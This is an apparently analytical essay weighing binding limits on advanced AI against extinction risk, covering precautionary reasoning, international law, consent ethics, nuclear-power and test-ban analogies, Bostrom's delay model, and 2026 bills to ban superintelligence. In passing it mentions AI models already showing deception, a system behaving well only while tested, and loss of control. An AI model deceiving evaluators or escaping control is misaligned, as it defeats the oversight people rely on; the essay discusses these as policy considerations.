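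Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty, in which no probability can be assigned to an outcome, exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal the odds they believe in. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out implied odds from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still be facing real uncertainty. He sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. But he also admits that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a risk lies between, for example, 1 and 5 percent. That is enough to decide on a limit that passes the break-even test at 1 percent, but not on one that passes only at 5 percent.

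Supporters of limits may be able to stress the worst case without claiming that the probability of extinction is unknowable. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are precise. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. On that view, supporters still need at least a rough probability of extinction, which an argument from unknown probabilities doesn't require.

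### Gardiner's conditions, applied to AI

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before the harm is proven. Gardiner's 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, defends a narrow version. He took its conditions from John Rawls, who thought maximin, or choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

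Extinction is clearly an outcome people could hardly accept. Advanced AI also comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, because nobody has observed a superintelligent system and there are no past cases to count.

The condition about gains is much harder to satisfy. Gardiner thought climate change qualified because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein doubts even that, and he expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. How much people would care about the lost gains depends largely on the scope of the limit. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's AI systems in use, and a healthy person with a comfortable income might care little about anything beyond them, but someone with a disease that only a more capable system could cure would care a great deal. Rawls's reasoning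 also assumes a minimum that people can be sure of, which nobody has here because a pandemic or a nuclear war could still happen without advanced AI.

The requirement that threats be realistic raises another problem. As Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it a low probability, so the principle relies on probabilities more than it appears to. People also misjudge which threats are realistic. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and the social theorist Jon Elster had said the same of nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein considers both examples badly out of date and takes them as a warning about such misjudgments.

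Gardiner's principle, read strictly, doesn't support broad limits on AI, because the gains are too large. Sunstein proposes a looser approach, in which regulators ask how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and what they would lose by avoiding that worst case. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. He also cites experiments in which people chose principles for distributing goods, and most wanted to maximise the average, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum. If people think about danger in the same way, they would accept many risks for the sake of growth but refuse ones that could leave everyone dead.

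In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Tokson (2024) applied maximin directly to AI. He was replying to an argument in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that AI extinction risk is too uncertain to guide policy and that the state shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson thinks that standard would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He notes that governments already act on pandemics and climate change without exact odds, and concludes that regulating AI now is better than waiting until someone can quantify the danger.

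This argument is convincing against the view that uncertainty rules out regulation, but it doesn't establish a case for strict limits. Tokson concedes that regulation would be unjustified if its uncertain damage to innovation outweighed AI's uncertain harms. He also argues that experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that someone builds superintelligent AI, that its goals conflict with ours and that it then wipes us out. If those estimates are reasonably good, a government can use expected loss and doesn't need maximin. The law he endorsed, California's SB 1047, would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it later that month.

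### Does international law already require action?

Druzin and colleagues make a stronger claim than Tokson. They argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

Their argument begins with the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Small island states had pressed this point in the climate negotiations a year earlier, when Vanuatu's ambassador said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life in human rights treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of those treaties, holds that states must guard against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life even if nobody has yet died. Private companies have no such duty under human rights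 law, but states must regulate them and must also prevent activities on their territory from causing harm abroad. From all this, they derive a duty for states to assess the dangers of AI and to license and supervise its developers.

The argument's weakest step is the one from environmental law to AI. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite authorities that disagree. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that in general international law it applies only to the environment. James Crawford, who sat as a judge at the International Court of Justice, suggested that precaution could be read as justifying regulation without requiring it.

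The International Court of Justice gave precaution a limited role in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said it would take precaution into account when interpreting the climate treaties, but it also observed that sustainable development, like the other guiding principles, "does not in itself create specific rights and obligations for States". According to *Climate*, a summary from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), the court found that states also have climate duties under customary law, which binds them whether or not they have joined the treaties. This part of the opinion helps Druzin and colleagues most, but those duties concern the environment. There is no comparable AI treaty to interpret. The nearest is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires its parties only to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

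The human rights argument has problems too. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. China has signed but never ratified the treaty that the committee monitors. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life also binds states as customary law, but that doesn't settle what it requires them to do about AI.

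Druzin and colleagues' strongest proposal is that governments keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms. This would shift the burden of proof from people who fear a technology to the sellers. Druzin and colleagues admit that this version of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, when it ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

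The law gives a country much better support for choosing to act than for using precaution to force an unwilling country to act. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body held that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. A country that restricted AI imports on safety grounds could cite that ruling in its defence.

### Risking other people's lives

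A company that builds something with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone risks eight billion lives, and hardly any of those people have agreed to it, whereas a patient who takes an experimental drug risks her own life. Suppose a man points a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at a sleeping stranger, pulls the trigger, and nothing happens. Most people would say he wronged the stranger, even if he left a large sum of money by the bed. Some philosophers infer that people have a right not to have others impose risks on them, however small the risk and whether or not harm follows.

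Everyday life exposes people to many risks they never agreed to. Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that a right not to be exposed to any such risk would forbid nearly everything. An American's lifetime chance of dying on the roads is about 1 in 100, the same as the risk from the company's gamble, yet hardly anyone thinks that driving to work wrongs every pedestrian on the route. Even people who never fly have about a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being killed on the ground by a crashing plane, according to a 2001 analysis by Kimberly Thompson and colleagues.

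Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, explains the difference through fairness. He thinks people do have a right not to have others impose risks on them, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Roads roughly pass this test. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, most people who face the risk also impose it, and voters can lower the speed limit. A few companies developing AI impose a risk on everyone, including people who may never share in the profits and can't vote on the rules. Imposing that risk fails the test unless the benefits spread widely and the people at risk have some say.

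Contractualism gives a more exact version of the argument. T. M. Scanlon, its best-known defender, holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. He compares people's objections one at a time rather than adding them up, which makes risk hard to handle. If the objection that counts comes from the person killed in a crash, it outweighs any single driver's convenience, and contractualists have to forbid driving.

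Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) avoids this by judging each person's prospects before anyone knows who will lose. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent disability. With a second vaccine, each child would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying and would otherwise recover fully. Frick thinks doctors may use the second vaccine, even though about 1,000 children would die, because it gives every child the better prospect. He would object if doctors already knew which 1,000 children would die.

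On this view the company must show that the gamble is justifiable to each person, given that person's own prospects, but it doesn't need anyone's actual agreement. A healthy child with 70 years ahead of her loses 0.7 years on average from a 1 percent chance of extinction. If she lives somewhere that AI will do little to help, she has a real complaint. But a patient who would gain a one-in-ten chance of ten more years loses one year on average if a government bans the technology. A contractualist who compares complaints one by one could side with the patient. At a 10 percent risk, the child loses seven years on average, and her complaint is far stronger.

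Supporters of limits can reply that exposing someone to death is worse than failing to rescue someone. A hospital may not impose a one-in-a-hundred risk of death on a bystander to improve a patient's chances, even if the patient's expected gain is greater than the bystander's expected loss. This seems right, and it is the best form of the argument from consent. But it implies that extinction is wrong only because of what happens to people now alive. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, accepted this in 2017, holding that people who never come to exist have no complaint. Frick thinks that humanity's survival matters for its own sake, but that claim has nothing to do with consent.

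The argument from consent is more useful for deciding who may take the risk than for setting the limit. It gives people at risk a reason to demand that no company or country decide alone. But it can't require everyone to agree, because one person could then veto any technology, and one government could veto any treaty to control it.

### When the limit has worst cases of its own

Precaution can also be a reason against limits. Sunstein warns that eliminating one worst case may impose high costs, create new uncertain risks, or give up "miracles", his term for uncertain but enormous benefits. He imagines a society that can't assign odds to dozens of possible catastrophes and pays to eliminate them one by one. It might have nothing left to spend on other serious hazards, including some with a 90 percent chance of occurring. And if two options have equally bad worst cases, a regulator might reasonably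 choose the one with the better best case.

The problem is worse for AI, because extinction could follow whether or not countries limit it. If careful countries stop developing AI, a reckless one may build superintelligence first and lose control of it, or a plague that AI could have stopped may kill everyone. Someone who follows maximin and takes these scenarios seriously has to rank the two options equally, because their worst outcomes are equally bad. Enforcing a limit everywhere might also require a world government that could become a permanent tyranny.

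Supporters of limits can reply that Gardiner's realism requirement lets them set aside far-fetched dangers, and that a plague only superintelligence could stop is a more speculative danger than losing control of a superintelligent system. They can also reply that extinction is irreversible, whereas people who regret a limit can lift it and still get most of the benefits later.

Requiring threats to be realistic helps less than it seems to. A reckless rival is a realistic threat, so it still counts heavily against a limit that only one country adopts. To choose between two realistic routes to extinction, people must judge which is more likely, and that is a judgement about probability even if they use no numbers. Irreversibility is the stronger reply, although limits can also cause harms that are permanent or hard to undo, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure, a rival's lead,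 or a tyranny.

So the replies succeed only when the main rivals have all joined the limit, when it covers little beyond the most dangerous systems, and when it ends unless governments renew it. Under those conditions a mistaken limit mostly causes delay, while a mistaken decision to proceed could lead to human extinction. Sunstein himself thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it", which is easier to accept when they can still remove the precautions.

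## The case against binding limits

Opponents of binding limits can accept that extinction would be terrible and even that its probability is not tiny. They object that governments would be coercing people based on a guess, that people would die because they lacked what the limit held back, and that enforcement would create new dangers. Many also think that preparing for particular harms would protect people better. We can test the claim about lost lives by looking at nuclear power, because governments restricted it partly out of fear and researchers have since estimated the resulting deaths.

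### Coercion on a guess

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the first objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because firms have to build products and reorganise work around them before a new capability has much effect. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent, but it was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because no observation made today is likely to settle whether war will happen.

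In a famous thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such power to a system that took instructions so literally. If a robot sent to buy paperclips in a hurry ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem, because developers can look for deception by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems.

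In the meantime, they say, the state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, the standard Tokson criticised. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), treats this as a matter of degree. It argues that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers and executive orders. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify keeping some products off the market.

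A legislature that banned superintelligence would be acting on a harm that hasn't been demonstrated, but it would still be following the normal lawmaking process. Whether the ban would restrict the wrong people depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. A company is at most indirectly responsible if a terrorist misuses its model, but it causes the harm itself if it loses control of a system it built.

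One reply is that a speculative risk can be worth acting on when the answer may come too late. If measurements of the asteroid had stayed ambiguous until 2031, space agencies would have had to start building a spacecraft to deflect it before they knew whether they needed one. Also, a system that behaves well only while people are testing it would pass the early tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Their argument is also narrower than its title suggests. A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, notes that it doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

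### The deaths that reactors prevented

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), by the NASA climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, estimates how many lives nuclear power had saved. They took the electricity that reactors generated between 1971 and 2009, assumed that fossil fuels (mostly coal) would otherwise have generated it, and multiplied by the number of deaths that each fuel's air pollution causes per unit of electricity. They used about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and about 3 for gas.

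*Nuclear power saves lives* (Policy Options, 2013) concludes that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. The corresponding estimate of deaths caused by nuclear power is about 4,900, according to *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (Discover, 2013). The main uncertainty is the number of deaths per unit of electricity. For Canada, the central estimate is 66,000 lives saved, with a range of 16,000 to 264,000. The worldwide upper estimate exceeds 7.5 million, according to *Life-saving case for nuclear* in World Nuclear News, an industry publication.

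Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected later in 2013 that efficiency and renewable energy, rather than coal, could have replaced reactors. The objection is fair for projections of the coming decades but weaker for the 1970s and 1980s, when wind and solar power barely existed. Others think Kharecha and Hansen counted too few deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues predicted that it would eventually cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe. Even with all of those added to Kharecha and Hansen's count, nuclear power would have prevented nearly 90 deaths for each one it caused.

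This figure measures what people gained from the reactors that governments allowed. To estimate what people lost through restraint, economists have studied Germany's nuclear phase-out. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed about 12 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, roughly half its total, according to emLab's *Out of phase*, an article by one of those economists. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of power plant operations. They used it to estimate what each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running, and compared this with actual generation. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

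One study of Germany's nuclear phaseout puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The 2019 working paper gave a higher figure, about $12 billion. In that version, local air pollution rose by around 12 percent and killed about 1,100 more people a year, at a cost of $8.7 billion, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. That is nearly $8 million per death.

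Avoiding accidents was probably not worth that much. Two major disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had occurred in roughly 14,500 years of reactor operation worldwide. At that rate, the eight reactors that Germany closed had about a 1-in-900 chance of a disaster each year. Even if a disaster cost €500 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the expected loss would be around €550 million a year, well below the low end of the range. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger for the closures to seem worthwhile.

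The estimate would be lower if it were based on years of life lost, because air pollution mostly kills old people. It also depends on how much wind and solar power Germany would have built if the reactors had stayed open. If the closures sped up that investment, they did less harm than the estimate suggests. But neither weakness makes it likely that the closures saved lives.

A rich democracy, frightened of nuclear accidents, accepted a larger danger that got less attention. Limiting AI could repeat that mistake if people die of diseases that a delayed system would have cured. However, regulators had thousands of reactor-years of experience with nuclear power, and they have no comparable experience with superintelligence. Superintelligence could also cause human extinction, while even the worst reactor accident leaves nearly everyone alive.

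### Safety rules and arms treaties

Germany closed its reactors although no arms control treaty required it to. In the United States, reactors finished after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 typically cost several times as much per unit of capacity as those finished around 1970. The causes included American safety rules, repeated redesign and falling productivity on building sites, but no arms control treaty.

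The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, placed few restrictions on civilian nuclear power. South Korea joined it in 1975, before its first power reactor started up, and now gets about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends around €150 million a year on safeguards. That is about six cents for each megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity generated worldwide, and a megawatt-hour typically sells for tens of euros. Plant operators bear some further costs.

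Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as well as inspections. These are real burdens of dealing with states that resist. But the deaths caused by nuclear fear resulted from domestic policy. They are a better argument against a national law that blocks useful AI products, or a licensing system so slow that few companies apply, than against an AI treaty.

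### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Test bans helped block one civilian use of nuclear explosions. In the late 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission began Project Plowshare, a programme to use them to dig canals and harbours and release natural gas. It carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The Sedan test of 1962, about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, moved some 12 million tons of earth and left a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert.

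The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed a year later. Because it forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border, it made large excavations very difficult. In 1970 a presidential commission studying a new canal through Central America concluded that nobody had shown nuclear excavation would work there. Underground explosions were still legal, and three tests in New Mexico and Colorado released natural gas. But the gas was radioactive, and consumers didn't want it. By 1974 these tests had cost about $82 million. By one estimate, 25 years of gas sales would recover only 15 to 40 percent of that. The programme ended in 1977.

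The Soviet Union went further, setting off more than 120 nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988. In 1966 its engineers used one to seal a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for almost three years. Others created underground storage caverns or produced shock waves that geologists used to map deep rock. An early test made a reservoir in Kazakhstan, but its debris reached Japan, and the United States questioned whether the test had broken the treaty.

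When states negotiated the comprehensive nuclear test ban in the 1990s, China asked for an exception for peaceful explosions, then gave it up in 1996. The other negotiators had good reason to refuse, because a device that can excavate a harbour could also be used as a weapon, and weapons designers can learn from testing it. The treaty allows a later conference to permit peaceful explosions, but only if no party objects.

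The loss from giving up peaceful nuclear explosions was probably small. Drillers now release gas from dense rock by pumping in water at high pressure, and they can usually stop a burning well by drilling another one to meet it. The American programme, Plowshare, was already failing because of its cost and a lack of public support. Decades of further testing might have produced cleaner devices and better uses, but Plowshare's promoters had promised far more than their tests delivered. That is a reason to be as suspicious of forecast benefits as of forecast disasters.

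In both nuclear cases, the harm from giving up the technology depended on what replaced it. Germany replaced its reactors partly with coal, which killed people, while the substitutes for nuclear excavation worked well. The harm from a ban on superintelligence would depend largely on whether less capable AI and human researchers could find the same cures, and how much later.

### What delay would cost people now alive

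*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives by far the largest estimates of the harm from delay. In 2013 Bostrom emphasised the 10^16 people who might live in the future, but here he considers only what would be best for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because ageing and disease will eventually kill everyone who isn't treated.

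He assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

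This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. Jones's thresholds were lower mainly because he assumed that AI would at most halve the death rate.

Delay is also an option, so Bostrom calculates how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk of extinction by a constant percentage each year. In his model, 1 person in 40 dies during each year of delay. Waiting is worthwhile only while the reduction in extinction risk makes up for those deaths. When the risk is 20 percent, it must fall by about two percentage points a year. The table shows the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming people value all future years equally.

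| Yearly fall in the risk | 1% risk at the start | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | No delay | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | No delay | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Discounting future years by 3 percent lengthens some of these delays. At that discount rate, people should never launch if the risk is 50 percent and never falls. The delay also depends on who is deciding. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a disaster and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

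These results rest partly on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. His model assumes 2.5 percent because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years. With a rate of 1 percent, which allows for today's population growing older, the best delay in his formula rises from 8 months to more than 8 years when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. At a starting risk of 10 percent, the best delay rises from nothing to about two years. At a starting risk of 1 percent, it is still best to launch immediately.

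The larger dispute is about what living people want. In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at LessWrong, an online forum, readers pointed out that people care whether their children live happily and whether humanity survives, which the main models leave out. Under the simple model, a launch certain to kill 19 people in 20 would be justified if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Readers also mentioned other ways to extend life and outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered and had isolated it to see what it implied. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

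Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, rejects Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but the label fits less well with his advice to then pause briefly before full deployment. He thinks researchers would learn much faster once they could study the actual system. In one scenario, where AGI arrives in five years and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months. Bostrom says none of this is enough by itself to support a particular policy, but a law that let companies build such a system and barred them from deploying it until it passed safety tests would fit the model well. He thinks such a law might be better in theory than an outright ban, although legislators would struggle to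 define the tests precisely enough.

If future generations count, the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay matter much less than the chance that something else ends humanity in that time. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs that chance against the progress of safety research and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year. If research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, people should launch AGI once the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If research cuts it by only a fiftieth each year, they should launch at about 5 percent. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks, which is a reason not to leave the timing to them.

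### Dangers that limits create

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes with less outside scrutiny. A treaty could lead to secret cheating, or to conflict between states that accuse each other of it. A temporary pause could also become permanent without a formal decision.

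He also worries about a rush when the pause ends. Suppose a treaty bans large training runs for five years, while the price of computing halves every two years and better methods halve the amount of computing needed for a given result every year. When the ban ended, a company with the same budget could train a system with about 180 times as much effective computing power as before the ban. AI would improve in one jump, without giving people a chance to get used to intermediate systems. The treaty could avoid this by gradually raising the limit on the size of training runs or by also covering chips and research, but broader coverage would bring more surveillance.

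Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to non-proliferation, meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, such as licences to build it or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Most products would also depend on a few companies' models, so one flaw could affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' employees would have the deep access that safety research needs.

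The argument that binding limits could create a monopoly is much stronger against a limit that exempts some developers than against one that binds all of them. If law and treaty prohibited everyone from building superintelligence, no company would gain a monopoly over it. The power would go to whoever enforced the prohibition. For this reason, Bostrom fears that tight global enforcement could eventually lead to a worldwide totalitarian system.

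In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of limits where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for each new model or restrict where researchers may travel. They cite the US government's attempts in the 1990s to control encryption software, which included export restrictions, proposals for built-in access to private messages, and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The episode supports their warning that governments overreach, but it is also evidence that a democracy can lift a mistaken limit and recover most of the benefit, as supporters of limits argue about delaying AI.

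The Trump administration refuses to slow AI, citing lost benefits and rivalry with other states. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called American technological dominance a matter of national security. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar argument but rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise. It argues that the United States must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks, precisely because AI is unlike earlier technologies. This argument, like the worry about a reckless rival, counts mainly against a limit that only one country adopts.

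Bostrom is least troubled by a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the lead at only a few months, which is shorter than some of the delays that are optimal in his model. A longer pause would need an agreement with competitors or a law that binds them.

### Preparing for the harm instead

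Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When the internet brought new kinds of attack, software companies paid people to report security flaws, tested their programs automatically and released fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have gained from them because they know their own systems best. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

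They would now pay for similar protection for hospitals, schools, power grids and small government offices. Against biological attacks, they would have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, have governments track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would work whether an attacker got help from AI or from a library. They also don't depend on keeping a technology secret, so a stolen or leaked model wouldn't undo them.

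Nobody can recover from extinction, which limits what resilience can do. Measures that prevent harm still help, since DNA screening might stop an engineered plague whoever designed it. But learning from failure requires surviving it. Software companies improved their defences after attacks that did billions of dollars of damage, while a society that loses control of a superintelligent system may not get a second attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge much of this, writing that if future AI is superintelligence, non-proliferation looks appealing and is "possibly even a necessary" intervention. Their case for relying on resilience therefore depends on their forecast that AI will remain controllable, which is the point in dispute.

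Resilience programs also have to compete for money and attention. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming, because Congress has to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience soon may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

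Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose is compatible with a narrow ban on superintelligence. Better early warning, protection for whistleblowers, research on risks and secure hospitals would be useful with or without a ban. The two approaches conflict over measures that spread powerful AI widely, such as releasing open-weight models so that defenders everywhere can use them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while governments become better prepared to change course.

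## How strict the limits should be

People who accept that the risk of extinction justifies some restraint still disagree about how much. Some want a law against building superintelligence. Others would cap the computing power used for any one system, impose limits only after a warning sign, or trust companies and governments to slow down voluntarily. A stricter limit removes more of the danger if it works, but it blocks more benefits and needs more enforcement.

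### Outlawing superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Andrea Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The letter is not binding, but Miotti's non-profit, ControlAI, has since drafted laws for Britain and the United States.

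Miotti thinks that merely slowing development would do nothing about the threat, because companies would still build a system nobody can control. He wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban superintelligence at home, make agreements with other states, and use the West's control of advanced chips to deter anyone who refuses.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind it, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody can safely test a finished system against that definition, so the draft also regulates the steps towards one. These include using large amounts of computing power, using AI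 to automate AI research, and building systems that can hack, manipulate people, acquire money, or develop weapons or other dangerous technology.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly built superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order its models destroyed. A developer couldn't claim as a defence that the work was meant to bring benefits.

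The draft ban is broader than Miotti suggests. Miotti presents it as narrow and says it leaves ordinary AI alone, but under the draft, a court would presume a substantial risk that a company's work could lead to superintelligence if that work materially improved an AI system's ability to hack without human direction. Models that get better at programming usually get better at hacking too, so many ordinary improvements could expose a developer to prosecution. Automating AI research carries the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence. These provisions make the ban harder to evade, but people would also have to give up more.

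The bill has little chance of becoming law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

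US Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to pursuing international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

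How strict the American ban would be depends on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' press release describes it as AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* summarizes the definition as also covering systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This broader definition would also ban artificial general intelligence, which would rule out many of the benefits that developers promise.

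The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Trump told the UN General Assembly the day before the bill's launch that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". He could veto the bill if it passed, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

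### A ban at one in a hundred

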